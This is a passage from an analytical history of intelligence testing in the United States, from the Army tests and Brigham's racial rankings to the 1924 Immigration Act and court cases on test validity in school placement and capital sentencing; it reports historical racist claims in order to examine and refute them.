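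Deportations for feeble-mindedness did rise, however. Goddard reported that they were about 350% above the average of the previous five years in 1913, and 570% above that same average in 1914. The Survey gave his experiment some of the credit, because it had impressed the government doctors. This is plausible, but Knox and his colleagues were introducing their own tests in the same years, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Goddard said that if the public wanted feeble-minded immigrants kept out, Congress would have to pay for rooms, interpreters and medical officers. He was sure that imbeciles should be deported, but less sure about morons, whose labour he thought the country might be able to use.

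### Goddard's later view

By the 1920s Goddard regarded *The Kallikak Family* as obsolete and believed he had made many mistakes in his early research. He kept the diagnosis of moron, but in 1928 he wrote that the condition was not incurable and that feeble-minded people did not generally need to live in institutions. He also conceded that testers had carelessly treated everyone with a mental age of twelve or less as feeble-minded, when only a small percentage of those who tested at twelve were unable to manage their own affairs. Most of the Jewish adults he had classed as feeble-minded at Ellis Island had mental ages between eight and eleven, and he had never established how many of them were unable to manage their own affairs.

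## The Army tests, Brigham's ranking of nations and the 1924 Immigration Act

Goddard's assistants tested fewer than 200 immigrants at Ellis Island. In 1917 and 1918 the US Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million recruits, many of them immigrants. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank nations and races. Congress passed a severe immigration law the next year, and historians disagree about whether the tests had much influence on it.

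When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist and president of the American Psychological Association, set up a committee on testing recruits that included Goddard and Terman. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*, they spent two weeks developing and trying out tests that could be given to whole groups. Yerkes (1918) wrote in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that the tests were meant to remove "mentally defective" men, balance the ability of different units, help personnel officers classify recruits, and find candidates for officer training. These were decisions about soldiers and units, and none required comparing nations.

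### Alpha and Beta

Recruits who could read English took the Alpha test, and the rest took Beta. *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) reprinted both. Alpha had eight parts. In one, men had a few seconds to carry out a spoken order, such as drawing a line that passed below one circle and above another. Other parts contained analogies, scrambled sentences and arithmetic problems, including one about how long a U-boat would take to cross a channel.

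Critics objected most to a part with 40 general-knowledge questions. Recruits had to know that Crisco was a food product, that the Pierce-Arrow car came from Buffalo, and that Brooklyn's baseball team was nicknamed the "Superbas". Brigham replied that nobody had to answer every question, and that intelligent people generally pick up more information. The second point is reasonable for people who have lived among the same advertisements and baseball teams, but recent immigrants had much less chance to learn these facts.

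Beta had seven parts, none of which required reading. The tasks included tracing mazes, counting the cubes in a drawing, continuing patterns of Xs and Os, and comparing long numbers. An examiner pointed and mimed while a silent demonstrator worked sample problems on a blackboard. Orderlies then walked around the room urging the men on with phrases such as "Do it", "Hurry up" and "Fix it". Each part lasted three minutes or less.

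Stephen Jay Gould later ridiculed Beta, especially the part in which men had to draw what was missing from a picture, such as a pig's tail, a tennis net or the horn of a phonograph. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) defended the test in *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test*. They accepted that conditions were often poor, with men taking the tests in mess halls and storage buildings and some sitting on the floor. But the commander of Camp Hancock in Georgia had collected 14 reports, and Gould quoted the only unfavourable one, in which an officer complained that men at the back could not hear. Only 4% of those who took Beta scored below 10 out of a possible 118, although Gould thought that vast numbers had scored zero because they did not understand what to do.

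The sorting between the two tests was less orderly. Some camps asked whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home, while others required a certain number of years at school. Men who did badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did badly on Beta were supposed to see an examiner individually, but the camps lacked the staff to retest everyone. Warne and colleagues argue that this did not spoil most men's scores, but concede that it makes comparisons between camps, or between Alpha and Beta, "shaky at best".

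The psychologists did have some evidence that test scores matched how well men did in the Army. Among 1,375 men at officer training camps, about nine in ten of those with the top two test grades received commissions, while more than half of those with grades below C+ failed. Company commanders also chose their ten best and ten poorest privates, and the best generally had higher scores. These results may slightly overstate the agreement, since a low score could sometimes keep a man from promotion. Still, this was the right kind of evidence for using the tests to sort soldiers.

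The Army made limited use of the results. Some officers ignored them, and others used them to spread ability evenly among units. According to Warne and colleagues, the Army discharged 0.5% of the men tested and sent another 1.25% to labouring units or to battalions that gave extra training. It never discharged anyone because of a test score alone, and it ended the programme soon after the war.

### An average mental age of 13

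During the war, each recruit received a letter grade from A to D−. To compare men who had taken different tests, Army statisticians later converted the results to a "combined scale" from 0 to 25. They worked out the conversion from 1,047 men who had taken both Alpha and Beta, and in many cases Terman's Stanford-Binet test as well. All 1,047 came from English-speaking countries. A further formula turned the combined score into a mental age:

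mental age = 0.778 × combined score + 2.606.

White recruits averaged 13.54 on the combined scale, which gives

0.778 × 13.54 + 2.606 = 13.1 years.

The tests supposedly showed that the average white recruit had a mental age of 13. Behavioral Scientist reports that around half of the recruits tested at or below the level of "moron", and that Yerkes concluded that feeble-mindedness was much more common than anyone had supposed. The psychologist Horace English summed up the public reaction in a 1922 magazine article, *Is America Feeble-minded?*: "There are so many stupid people!" Gould wrote that the figure of 13 became a rallying point for eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children (quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*).

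The alarm depended on treating a mental age as a diagnosis. Brigham's table of scores implies that about 29% of the white recruits had a mental age below 12 and about 48% had one below 13. Moving the cutoff from 12 to 13 would therefore reclassify almost one man in five. Goddard's figures from Ellis Island had been just as sensitive to the cutoff he chose. It is much more likely that the standard was wrong than that nearly half of these men were feeble-minded. Feeble-minded adults should have had trouble looking after themselves, but most of these men had held jobs and went on to regular Army duty.

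### Brigham's ranking of nations

Brigham was an assistant professor at Princeton who had helped prepare the Army tests. Charles W. Gould (not the later critic), who had written in favour of "pure-bred races", proposed and sponsored the book. Yerkes read the manuscript several times and wrote a foreword in which he recommended the book to lawmakers as containing "not theories or opinions but facts".

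The data covered 81,465 white recruits whom Brigham counted as born in the United States, 12,492 born abroad, and 23,596 Black recruits. Brigham ranked 16 foreign countries by average score. These are some of them, with the mental ages that the Army's formula gives:

| Born in | Men | Average combined score | Mental age |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 411 | 14.87 | 14.2 |
| Holland | 140 | 14.32 | 13.7 |
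| Germany | 308 | 13.88 | 13.4 |
| United States (white) | 81,465 | 13.77 | 13.3 |
| Sweden | 691 | 13.30 | 13.0 |
| Ireland | 658 | 12.32 | 12.2 |
| Greece | 572 | 11.90 | 11.9 |
| Russia | 2,340 | 11.34 | 11.4 |
| Italy | 4,009 | 11.01 | 11.2 |
| Poland | 382 | 10.74 | 11.0 |

These samples were far larger than Goddard's, and Brigham showed that most of the gaps were too big to be accidents of sampling. He admitted that the tests had misjudged some individuals, but expected such errors to even out in a large group because they should be as common among recruits born in Russia as among those born in Sweden. This assumes measurement invariance. Random errors even out in a large sample, but a disadvantage shared by most Russian-born recruits would remain however many were tested.

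Brigham then divided Europeans into three races, following Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*: "Nordics" from the north, "Alpines" from the centre and east, and "Mediterraneans" from the south. The Army had recorded only where a man was born, so Brigham, who apologised for being a novice in anthropology, estimated the racial make-up of each country. He put Sweden at 100% Nordic, Germany at 40% Nordic and 60% Alpine, Ireland at 30% Nordic and 70% Mediterranean, and Italy at 5% Nordic, 25% Alpine and 70% Mediterranean.

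Next he divided each country's scores in those proportions. For example, he credited 30% of the Irish results to the Nordics and 70% to the Mediterraneans, giving both parts the same spread of scores. He then combined the countries and got averages of 13.28 for Nordics, 11.67 for Alpines and 11.43 for Mediterraneans. He placed Black recruits, who averaged 10.41, below all three.

Nobody had classified any recruit by race. The method gave "Nordic" and "Mediterranean" recruits from the same country the same average, so the three racial averages were only the national averages mixed in different proportions. Any other cause of the differences between countries would have produced the same three numbers, so they could not show that race was the cause.

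Brigham tested one rival explanation, that the Nordics did well because so many of them came from English-speaking countries. When he removed England, Scotland, Ireland and Canada, the remaining Nordics still averaged 12.97, well above the Alpines, and he concluded that the cause was race, not language. But recruits from non-English-speaking countries could still differ in schooling and in how long they had lived in America. Sweden supplied 7.3% of immigrants in 1887–1897 and only 1.5% in 1913–1917, while Italy's share rose from 12.4% to 20%. A typical Swedish recruit had therefore probably been in the country longer than a typical Italian. Brigham could not check this because the Army's figures for each country did not separate recruits by length of residence.

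### Years in America

Brigham did have those figures for the foreign-born recruits as a whole:

| Years in the United States | Men | Average combined score | Share who took Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6–10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% |
| 11–15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16–20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% |

Immigrants who had been in the country for more than 20 years did as well as U.S.-born white recruits, who averaged 13.77. The obvious explanation is that immigrants did better as they learned English, went to American schools and got used to American ways. The Army's report had suggested that men who had lived in the country longer might simply be better adapted to the examination, but left the question open.

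Brigham, however, argued that the tests measured inborn intelligence, which does not increase with time in the country. He therefore concluded from the table that the men who had come earlier had been more intelligent from the start, and that immigrants to America had been getting steadily less intelligent since about 1902.

His main argument compared Alpha with Beta, which needed no English. He reasoned that if learning English explained the rise, scores should have risen on Alpha and stayed level on Beta. Among men graded on Alpha, the average was about 1.1 points higher in the longest-settled group than in the newest. Among men graded on Beta, it was about 1.1 points higher after 16 to 20 years than among new arrivals, though slightly lower in the longest-settled group than at 16 to 20 years. Brigham concluded that the differences in scores reflected real differences in native intelligence.

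This argument works only if experience of American life had no effect on Beta scores. But men did better on Beta if they were used to pencils, written numbers, pictures with missing parts and working against the clock. One examiner remembered decades later how hard some men had tried who had never held a pencil before. If years in America made these things more familiar, Beta scores would have risen too.

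Another weakness is that different sorts of men took each test. Only one in five recent arrivals took Alpha, compared with almost three in four of those who had been in the country longest. As more immigrants learned to read English, they moved from the Beta group to the Alpha group, which changed the average of both. If the proportions taking each test had stayed as they were among the newest arrivals, while the averages on each test rose as Brigham reported, the combined score would have risen by about 0.8 points instead of 2.4. Most of the increase was therefore associated with the move to Alpha, and so with the ability to read English. Brigham had not ruled out that English itself raised the scores, though this doesn't prove that it did, since abler men may also have learned English sooner.

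The choice of test could also make a large difference to scores. When statisticians converted the results of 4,893 men who had sat both tests to the combined scale, the men averaged 10.78 on Alpha and 12.16 on Beta. The Army said many of them had done badly on Alpha because of language. The gap of 1.4 points is nearly as large as the one between Germany and Ireland. Brigham pointed out that the Army had used only the Beta scores of these men. He also calculated that even if a quarter of the newest immigrants graded on Alpha should have been graded on Beta, correcting this would add just 0.06 points to their group's average. His calculation does not account for immigrants for whom Beta was also harder.

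The timing of the drop in scores also fits Brigham's account badly. By his own figures, the countries that immigrants came from changed most sharply between 1887–1897 and 1898–1902, yet scores barely fell between these two groups. The big drop, from 13.55 to 12.47, came with the immigrants of 1903–1907, who were from much the same countries as the group just before them. Brigham acknowledged that race could not fully explain this and argued that each race must also have been sending worse and worse representatives, but he had no independent evidence of such a decline.

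Schooling explains the drop more simply. The draft took men up to age 31, so those who had been in America for more than 20 years had arrived before age 11, and those who had been there for 16 to 20 years had arrived by 15. Many of these men would have attended American schools, while most of the newest arrivals had come as adults.

Warne and colleagues report that among men who had left school after the fourth grade, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born on both Alpha and Beta. Among those who had reached the eighth grade, the native-born led on Beta by only 1.9 points out of 118. Warne and colleagues use these figures to show that immigrants understood the instructions, but the figures also suggest that much of the gap between natives and immigrants came from schooling. Brigham distrusted such comparisons because he thought that less able pupils dropped out sooner,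 so matching people on schooling would hide real differences in ability. That assumption is reasonable for pupils with equal opportunities, but poor for people from villages where few children could stay at school.

Brigham was also inconsistent about schooling. Discussing why northern Black recruits outscored southern ones, he wrote that no psychologist would deny that the tests measured educational opportunity "to some extent". He also considered the objection that the tests favoured people used to American life, and answered that if so, "we are indeed fortunate, for this is America". In his view, an immigrant who could not cope with a typically American situation was undesirable anyway. That might be an argument for preferring immigrants who adapt quickly, but Brigham could not make it and still claim that the scores measured inborn intelligence.

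The data support familiarity and schooling as explanations much better than a decline in the quality of immigrants. They cannot fully settle the question, because the Army tested each group of arrivals only once, and some groups may have differed in ability. Testing the same immigrants on arrival and again ten years later would have been far more informative.

Other scholars quickly noticed the problem. The anthropologist Franz Boas, in an article reported in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*, attacked Brigham's conclusion that Italians who had come 20 years earlier were much superior to recent arrivals. Zipory writes that scientists generally gave the book bad reviews, arguing that its data pointed to education as the main influence on scores. According to Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator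 at Langston University, reviewed the book in 1924 and warned that such tests had often become "funds for propaganda and encouragement for prejudice". He urged Black students to learn in detail how the tests worked.

### The quota laws

Brigham concluded that American intelligence was declining and would decline faster as races mixed. He wanted immigration to be restricted and "highly selective", though he thought this would bring only slight relief. He considered it more important to stop "defective strains" already in the population from reproducing.

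When the book appeared, the United States already limited immigration by nationality. The idea came from William Husband, the chief administrator of an earlier government commission on immigration, according to Brewminate's *The 41-Volume Government Report That Turned Immigration into a Problem*. Husband proposed that the number admitted each year from any country should be at most 5% of the people from that country whom the 1910 census had counted in the United States. Congress lowered the figure to 3% in a temporary law of 1921. The 1924 Act lowered it again, to 2%, and replaced the 1910 census with the one from 1890:

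1921 quota = 3% of the group's US population in 1910

1924 quota = 2% of the group's US population in 1890.

The change of census mattered more than the change of percentage for southern and eastern Europeans, most of whom had arrived after 1890. Suppose a million people from one country were living in the United States in 1910, but only 150,000 in 1890. The first formula would admit 30,000 a year and the second 3,000. If another country had a million in both years, its quota would fall only from 30,000 to 20,000. Congress chose the formula to have this effect. Asians received no quotas, while people from the Western Hemisphere were exempt from the limits.

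Neither formula used a test score. Brigham had, however, objected that the 1921 law gave preference to the "Alpine Slav". He estimated that its quotas would produce a stream of immigrants who were 35% Nordic, 45% Alpine and 20% Mediterranean. Basing the quotas on the older 1890 census gave Brigham more of what he wanted, which is one reason later writers connected his book with the Act.

### Did the tests influence Congress?

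Kamin and Gould argued that the Army test results influenced the 1924 Act. Zipory, following Gould, writes that Brigham's book supported the eugenic arguments made to Congress in hearings before the Act. Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test* likewise calls the results "influential" in shaping the policy and describes them as ammunition for eugenicists.

Snyderman and Herrnstein checked this claim in their 1983 article by reading the Act, the committee hearings and more than 600 pages of debate in Congress, and by looking at what psychologists of the time had written. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised their findings for Econlib (2011). The Act does not mention intelligence tests. Test results on immigrants came up briefly in the hearings, where people mostly ignored or criticised them. They came up once in the debates, where a critic attacked them and nobody defended them. The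 committees did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify, and nobody put their writings into the record. Psychologists also did not agree that the immigrants' lower scores were hereditary or justified restriction.

Snyderman and Herrnstein also suggested that the silence arose because the scores of recruits from different nations overlapped a great deal, which would have been awkward for supporters of the Act. By Brigham's figures, about one in seven Italian recruits scored above the average for white recruits born in America, and more than half of the German recruits scored below it. A law based on intelligence would have required testing individuals, and would have admitted many Italians and turned away many Germans.

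The main reply concerns Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State and advised the House immigration committee on eugenics. Behavioral Scientist reports that Laughlin warned members of Congress that immigrants were polluting the national stock, and presents the Act as the result. Observational Epidemiology's *From Wikipedia* (2014), a blog post quoting the encyclopedia, adds that he made very effective use of Brigham's book in the 1924 debates.

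Laughlin's position shows that eugenics had a direct route into the committee, which counting mentions of test scores could miss. But eugenicists had evidence besides test scores. Laughlin's best-known testimony, from 1922, relied on how many people of each nationality were in American prisons, asylums and other institutions. The claim about Brigham's book is harder to accept, given how little Snyderman and Herrnstein found about test results in the hearings and debates.

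Their method could miss some of the tests' influence. A congressman might have read about the Army tests in a newspaper, become more hostile to Italians, and never mentioned the tests in a speech. Laughlin or others could also have discussed them with committee members in private. But the tests were famous, and supporters of the Act were looking for good arguments. If they had thought the scores would persuade their colleagues, they would probably have cited them more than once in 600 pages.

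They also had many other reasons to want the law. Long before the Army tests, Woodrow Wilson had written of "men of the lowest class from the south of Italy", and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge had complained that immigration was increasing fastest from the "races most alien" to Americans (both quoted in King, *A Less Intelligent Class*). By the 1920s, concern about national unity had become more prominent than economic arguments, according to a thesis by Vilja Lehtinen quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*. Voters were also pressing Congress. The Congressional Record (1924) lists a petition from citizens of Minneapolis in favour of the immigration bill alongside another that objected to the use of the 1890 census.

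Part of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. If the tests caused the Act, Congress would have passed a weaker law or none without them. That is unlikely, because the quota system and the hostility to southern and eastern Europeans both came first, and members of Congress hardly used the scores. Caplan reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the law to public opinion, although he suspects that many early testers did favour restriction.

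The tests could still have lent authority to a policy that people supported for other reasons. The evidence for this is better, but most of it comes from outside Congress. A university press published Brigham's book a year before the Act, and Yerkes recommended it to lawmakers in his foreword. Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* argues that Brigham's book confirmed many people's prejudices and so helped to justify discrimination. A reader who already disliked Polish immigrants could now cite a Princeton psychologist and a sample of more than 100,000 men. It is impossible to tell from the surviving record how many people changed their minds or became more confident in their views because of this.

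### Brigham's withdrawal

Brigham retracted his conclusions in the 1930 article "Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups". By then he had adapted Army Alpha into a college admissions test, the SAT, and knew more about the effects of adding together scores from different tasks.

One of his reasons was that newer research indicated the parts of Alpha did not all measure the same ability, so the total had no clear meaning. Two men could get the same total by being good at quite different things. It made even less sense to combine Alpha, Beta and the individual tests in a single scale and treat a score from one as equal to a score from another. Every average in Brigham's ranking of nations had depended on that scale.

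His other reason was that a test in a particular language could fairly compare only people who had had an equal chance to learn it. This excluded people raised in homes where the family spoke another language, or two languages. In 1923 he had argued at length that language did not distort the results.

Brigham retracted his study six years after the Act, calling it "without foundation". Quotas based on nationality remained part of American law until 1965.

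## School segregation, and the courts' demand that a test fit its use

Congress never made an immigrant's admission depend on an intelligence test, but American schools soon used test scores to decide what to teach a child. The tests were modelled on Terman's Stanford-Binet of 1916. Terman described its norm group in *The measurement of intelligence*. He chose schools in neighbourhoods of average social standing, tested every child within two months of a birthday, and then left out those born abroad. About 1,000 children remained, 905 of them aged 5 to 14. The sample was much larger than Binet's, and the birthday rule stopped teachers from picking whom to test. But the sample set a standard only for children who had grown up much like those in it.

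Terman believed the test measured a fixed, inherited capacity. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal district judge in California quoted his account of "borderline" children, with IQs of roughly 70 to 80. Terman called this level of intelligence "very, very common among Spanish-Indian and Mexican families of the Southwest" and among Black people, and thought the cause was racial or at least inherited within families. He wrote that no amount of schooling would make such children intelligent voters, and that schools should segregate them in special classes with practical lessons.

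Terman proposed these classes for low scorers of any race. But his norm group could not support what he wrote about Mexican American and Black families, because he had not designed it to compare races. He predicted that future experiments would discover the racial differences. Like Binet, he had no trial showing that low scorers learned more in a separate class.

A trained examiner had to give the Stanford-Binet to one child at a time. After the First World War, Terman, Yerkes and others adapted the Army's methods to produce the National Intelligence Tests, which a teacher could give to a whole class. In 1922 Terman proposed sorting pupils into five tracks, from gifted to special, with about 65% of pupils in the middle track. By 1925, most of the cities that replied to a US Bureau of Education survey were using group tests to sort elementary pupils.

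California passed its first law on classes for "mentally retarded" children in 1921. The state's superintendent of schools estimated that 9,000 pupils were feeble-minded, and cited a survey under Terman's direction that classed 4.9% of pupils in one county's rural schools that way. The superintendent blamed the high rate partly on the county's foreign-born population, and did not consider that the test might be harder for immigrants' children. By 1927 the state had about 10,000 pupils with IQs below 80 and 5,322 pupils in special schools or classes.

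### Bond and Sánchez

In 1924, Horace Mann Bond, who had warned that such tests encouraged prejudice, used the Army's scores to argue against the theory that they reflected inherited racial ability. White recruits from states with better schools had scored higher than those from states with worse ones, and Black recruits from Illinois had scored higher than white recruits from several southern states.

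In *Negro Intelligence and Selective Migration* (1935), the psychologist Otto Klineberg investigated a reply that defenders of the theory could make, that abler Black families had moved north. Among Black children in New York who had been born in the South, those who had lived in the city longer had higher scores, and the school records of children who left the South were not unusually good. This evidence was much better than what Bond had in 1924, and it supported the same conclusion.

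George Sánchez, an educator from New Mexico, made a more general argument in *Bilingualism and Mental Measures* (1934). He held that a test is valid for a child only if its items are as common in that child's experience as in the experience of the norm group. Translating the questions into Spanish was not enough. Goddard's use of interpreters had already shown this, though Goddard did not notice. Sánchez also thought that the school had a duty to give children the experiences that the test assumed. If it had not, a low score might measure the school's work.

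Sánchez's condition is close to measurement invariance, which psychologists later defined mathematically. His version is too strict if we apply it item by item, since a test can contain some unfamiliar material and still rank children correctly. But the burden he placed on testers was reasonable, and American courts took more than thirty years to impose a similar one.

### Test scores as a defence of segregation

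Southern states had separated Black and white pupils by law long before intelligence tests existed. Psychologists became useful to those states when civil rights lawyers began to present evidence that separation harmed Black children. In 1952 Henry Garrett, head of Columbia University's psychology department and a former president of the American Psychological Association, testified for Virginia in a case about the schools of Prince Edward County. He argued that if facilities were equal, Black pupils would get a better high-school education in separate schools, given Virginia's customs. The federal court upheld segregation and ordered the county to equalise its facilities. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1954 as part of *Brown v. Board of Education*.

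Garrett's argument in 1952 relied more on local custom than on test scores. After *Brown*, scores became central because segregationists needed a reason for separate schools other than race itself. In Savannah, Georgia, Black pupils sued to end separate schooling, and a group of white pupils joined the case to argue that race was only a convenient index of differences in ability to learn. Judge Frank Scarlett of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia accepted that argument in *Stell v. Savannah-Chatham County Board of Education* (1963).

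The evidence came from a testing programme that R. T. Osborne, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, had designed to help the schools adapt their teaching and advise individual pupils. Since 1954 the schools had tested every pupil in grades 6, 8, 10 and 12. In reading, Black pupils were two years behind white pupils in the sixth grade and more than three years behind in the twelfth. In the tenth grade the median IQ was 103 for white pupils and 81 for Black pupils.

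Osborne also matched Black and white sixth-graders with equal scores and followed them. By the eighth grade a gap had opened, and it kept growing. To find enough pairs, Osborne had to take white pupils from the lowest quarter of their group and Black pupils from the highest quarter of theirs. Some of the later gap was therefore to be expected whatever its cause, because people with unusual scores for their group tend to score closer to its average the next time. Suppose that the two groups average 100 and 80, and that scores two years apart correlate 0.8. If a white pupil and a Black pupil both score 90, we would expect their next scores to be

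100 − 0.8 × 10 = 92 and 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 88.

This probably doesn't explain all of the gap, which kept growing. But the pupils had also spent those years in separate schools, so the study could not show that heredity caused it.

Garrett testified again, this time saying that the differences were inherent and too large for Black and white pupils to be taught together. He cited studies from Wilmington, North Carolina, that found the same 19-point gap in 1925 and 1960, although Black families' economic and educational conditions had improved. That would be good evidence of an inherent difference only if white families' conditions had stayed the same. The Black pupils' lawyers called no experts to make this point. They conceded that the scores differed and argued that *Brown* had already settled the matter. Scarlett, having heard only one side on the cause of the gap, found that the environment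 accounted for a negligible part of it and dismissed the case.

The treatment of high scorers is the best evidence that test scores were not the reason the schools were kept separate. Ernest van den Haag, a professor of social philosophy, testified that even a Black pupil who could keep up with a white class should not transfer to one, so by his reasoning no score would have been high enough. He thought the pupil would lose a sense of achievement and belonging, and that those left behind would feel rejected.

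In *Stell* (1964), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling, holding that lower courts had to follow *Brown* whatever they thought of its facts. Judge Griffin Bell wrote that the "real fallacy" in the argument was that the district separated pupils by race because the averages differed, even though many Black pupils overlapped with white pupils in achievement and aptitude. Bell accepted that schools could assign individual pupils by intelligence or achievement, as long as race played no part. By then the district had let pupils entering the twelfth grade apply for transfers, and it had approved 21 of the 24 Black pupils who applied.

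Bell's reasoning did not depend on why the averages differed. Even if Garrett had been right about heredity, a group average would still have been a poor way to place a pupil whose own score was on file. But the decision left open what a district could do with a test that misjudged individuals.

### What the courts required

Washington, D.C., ended legal segregation in its schools in 1954 and introduced tracks in its high schools two years later. The schools used aptitude tests to help place pupils in separate curricula, from "Basic" to "Honors". In *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), Judge Skelly Wright of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that these tests had been standardised mainly on white middle-class children. Their scores put poor and Black children in the lower tracks, where a reduced curriculum and a lack of remedial teaching gave them little chance of getting out.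 Wright held that this denied them equal educational opportunity, and abolished the track system. According to *The Magic of Numbers is Strong* (McNamara, 2023), the case is best known as the first federal ruling against discriminatory use of standardised tests in tracking.

Wright's point about the norm group gave reason to suspect that the tests misjudged Black pupils, but it did not prove it. A test normed on one group may work well in another, and only a study of both can show whether it does. His stronger evidence concerned what happened after the test. The typical mostly Black elementary school spent $292 a year on each pupil, compared with $392 at the typical mostly white one, and poor and Black children fell further behind in reading as they moved up through the schools. A low score at twelve could easily reflect six years of worse schooling, and pupils placed in the lower track then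 received more of the same.

The Supreme Court set out the general rule in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had openly confined Black workers at a North Carolina power station to its labouring department. On the day in 1965 when the Civil Rights Act made this illegal, it began requiring new workers in every other department to pass two general aptitude tests. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job, and white employees who had never taken them were doing the work well enough. The Court held that if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer must show that it has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

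Employers could meet this standard. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court let the District of Columbia's police keep a verbal test that Black applicants failed more often, partly because scores predicted how recruits did in police training. This criterion evidence covered success in training, not performance in police work.

*Larry P.* extended the demand for validation to schools. Black children made up about 10% of California's pupils but 25% of those in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", and the state had required an IQ test before placement. By the 1970s, federal regulations required schools to use tests validated "for the specific purpose for which they are used". Judge Robert Peckham ruled that California had not met this requirement, writing that validation for Black children had been "assumed, not established".

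Peckham had good grounds for this. David Wechsler, whose scales many schools used, had written in 1944 that his norms did not apply to Black Americans, because he had based them only on white people. When publishers added Black children to the norm groups in the 1970s, they left the questions almost unchanged. They had once adjusted the tests so that boys and girls would have equal averages, but had never systematically studied why Black and white children answered particular items differently.

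The state replied that IQ scores predicted school performance. Peckham found little research on whether they did so for Black children. One study found correlations between scores and grades of 0.14 for 201 Black pupils and 0.25 for 430 white pupils, and another found 0.20 and 0.46. Peckham treated the differences as evidence that the test worked less well for Black children. The difference in the first study could well be due to chance, and a defence expert pointed out that Black pupils' scores were also less spread out, which lowers a correlation. The low correlations in that study matter more than the difference between them. A correlation of 0.14 means that scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in grades, which is a weak basis for removing a child from ordinary classes.

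Peckham also explained why even a good prediction would not have been enough. An employer may turn away someone who will probably do the job badly, but a school's purpose is to teach children, so it can't refuse those who will probably learn slowly. California's special classes taught fewer academic skills, so pupils placed in them would fall further behind, which would appear to confirm the test. To justify the placement, the state needed evidence that the test identified children who could not benefit from ordinary classes, even with extra help. Binet's commission had asked for much the same in 1904.

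The ruling barred schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes. An appeals court upheld it 2–1 in 1984. In Education Week (1984), the American Psychological Association's lawyer described the case as the first in which courts had examined the validity of individual intelligence tests for minority pupils. The appeals court later withdrew its support for Peckham's finding of deliberate discrimination but still upheld the part of the ruling about validation.

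One objection to *Larry P.* is that Peckham accepted weaker evidence for the alternatives than he required for the tests. He relied on school officials' testimony that placements had gone well since California suspended IQ testing in 1975. In an opinion article for Education Week (1987), a supporter of IQ tests argued that using other measures as substitute tests of ability might break the same validation rule. That criticism is fair, because a teacher's impression can also be biased and has no norm group to check.

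A year after *Larry P.*, a federal judge in Chicago reached the opposite conclusion about the same tests. In *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady read the questions one by one and decided that only one item on the Stanford-Binet and eight on Wechsler's scales were biased against Black children. He allowed the schools to keep using the tests alongside other criteria.

Grady was right that a score matters less when it is only one part of an assessment, but reading the questions is an unreliable way to find bias. In *Larry P.*, witnesses discussed a question about what to do if a smaller child hits you. Black six- and seven-year-olds gave the "wrong" answer more than twice as often as white children, and few readers would have predicted that from the wording. Even this figure is incomplete, because it doesn't compare Black and white children who do equally well on the rest of the test.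 Neither judge had such data. Peckham ruled against the state because it had the burden of producing them, which was the better approach when children faced years in a class that few of them left.

California has since come closer to measuring what the decision depends on. According to the California Department of Education, schools may now assess a learning disability by how a pupil responds to extra teaching, without an IQ test.

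### Hall v. Florida and the error in a score

An accurate and unbiased test can still misclassify people near a cut score. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and left the states to decide how to identify them. The usual definition requires low intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with the skills of daily life, and onset in childhood. Florida's courts read the state's law to mean that anyone who scored above 70 on an IQ test did not have low enough intellectual functioning, and could not present evidence of difficulty with daily life.

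Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for a 1978 murder. His teachers had repeatedly described him as mentally retarded, and a sentencing judge had found substantial evidence that he had been so all his life. Florida's rule disregarded this evidence because Hall had an IQ score of 71, and the cutoff was 70. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number," and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four.

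The argument depends on the standard error of measurement (SEM), which describes how much a person's score would vary if the person could take equivalent tests many times without learning from them. Health, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses all contribute. For a test on which scores have a standard deviation of 15,

SEM = 15 × √(1 − reliability),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such errors. A reliability of 0.97, which is excellent, gives an SEM of about 2.6. Kennedy's figures imply one of 2.5. About 68% of the time a score falls within one SEM of the person's true score, and about 95% of the time within two, so a score of 71 gives ranges of

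71 ± 2.5 = 68.5 to 73.5 and 71 ± 5 = 66 to 76.

We can also estimate the chance that the true score is 70 or below, if we assume that errors follow a normal curve and that no true score in this region was likelier than another beforehand:

| Score on the test | 95% range | Chance that the true score is 70 or below | Could the defendant go on to other evidence in Florida? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 to 75 | 50% | Yes |
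| 71 | 66 to 76 | 34% | No |
| 73 | 68 to 78 | 12% | No |
| 75 | 70 to 80 | 2% | No |

Scoring 71 instead of 70 lowers the chance that a defendant's true score is 70 or below from a half to a third, but under Florida's rule that one point barred the defendant from presenting other evidence of intellectual disability. The Court required states to allow such evidence whenever the score falls within the test's margin of error, which it took to extend up to 75.

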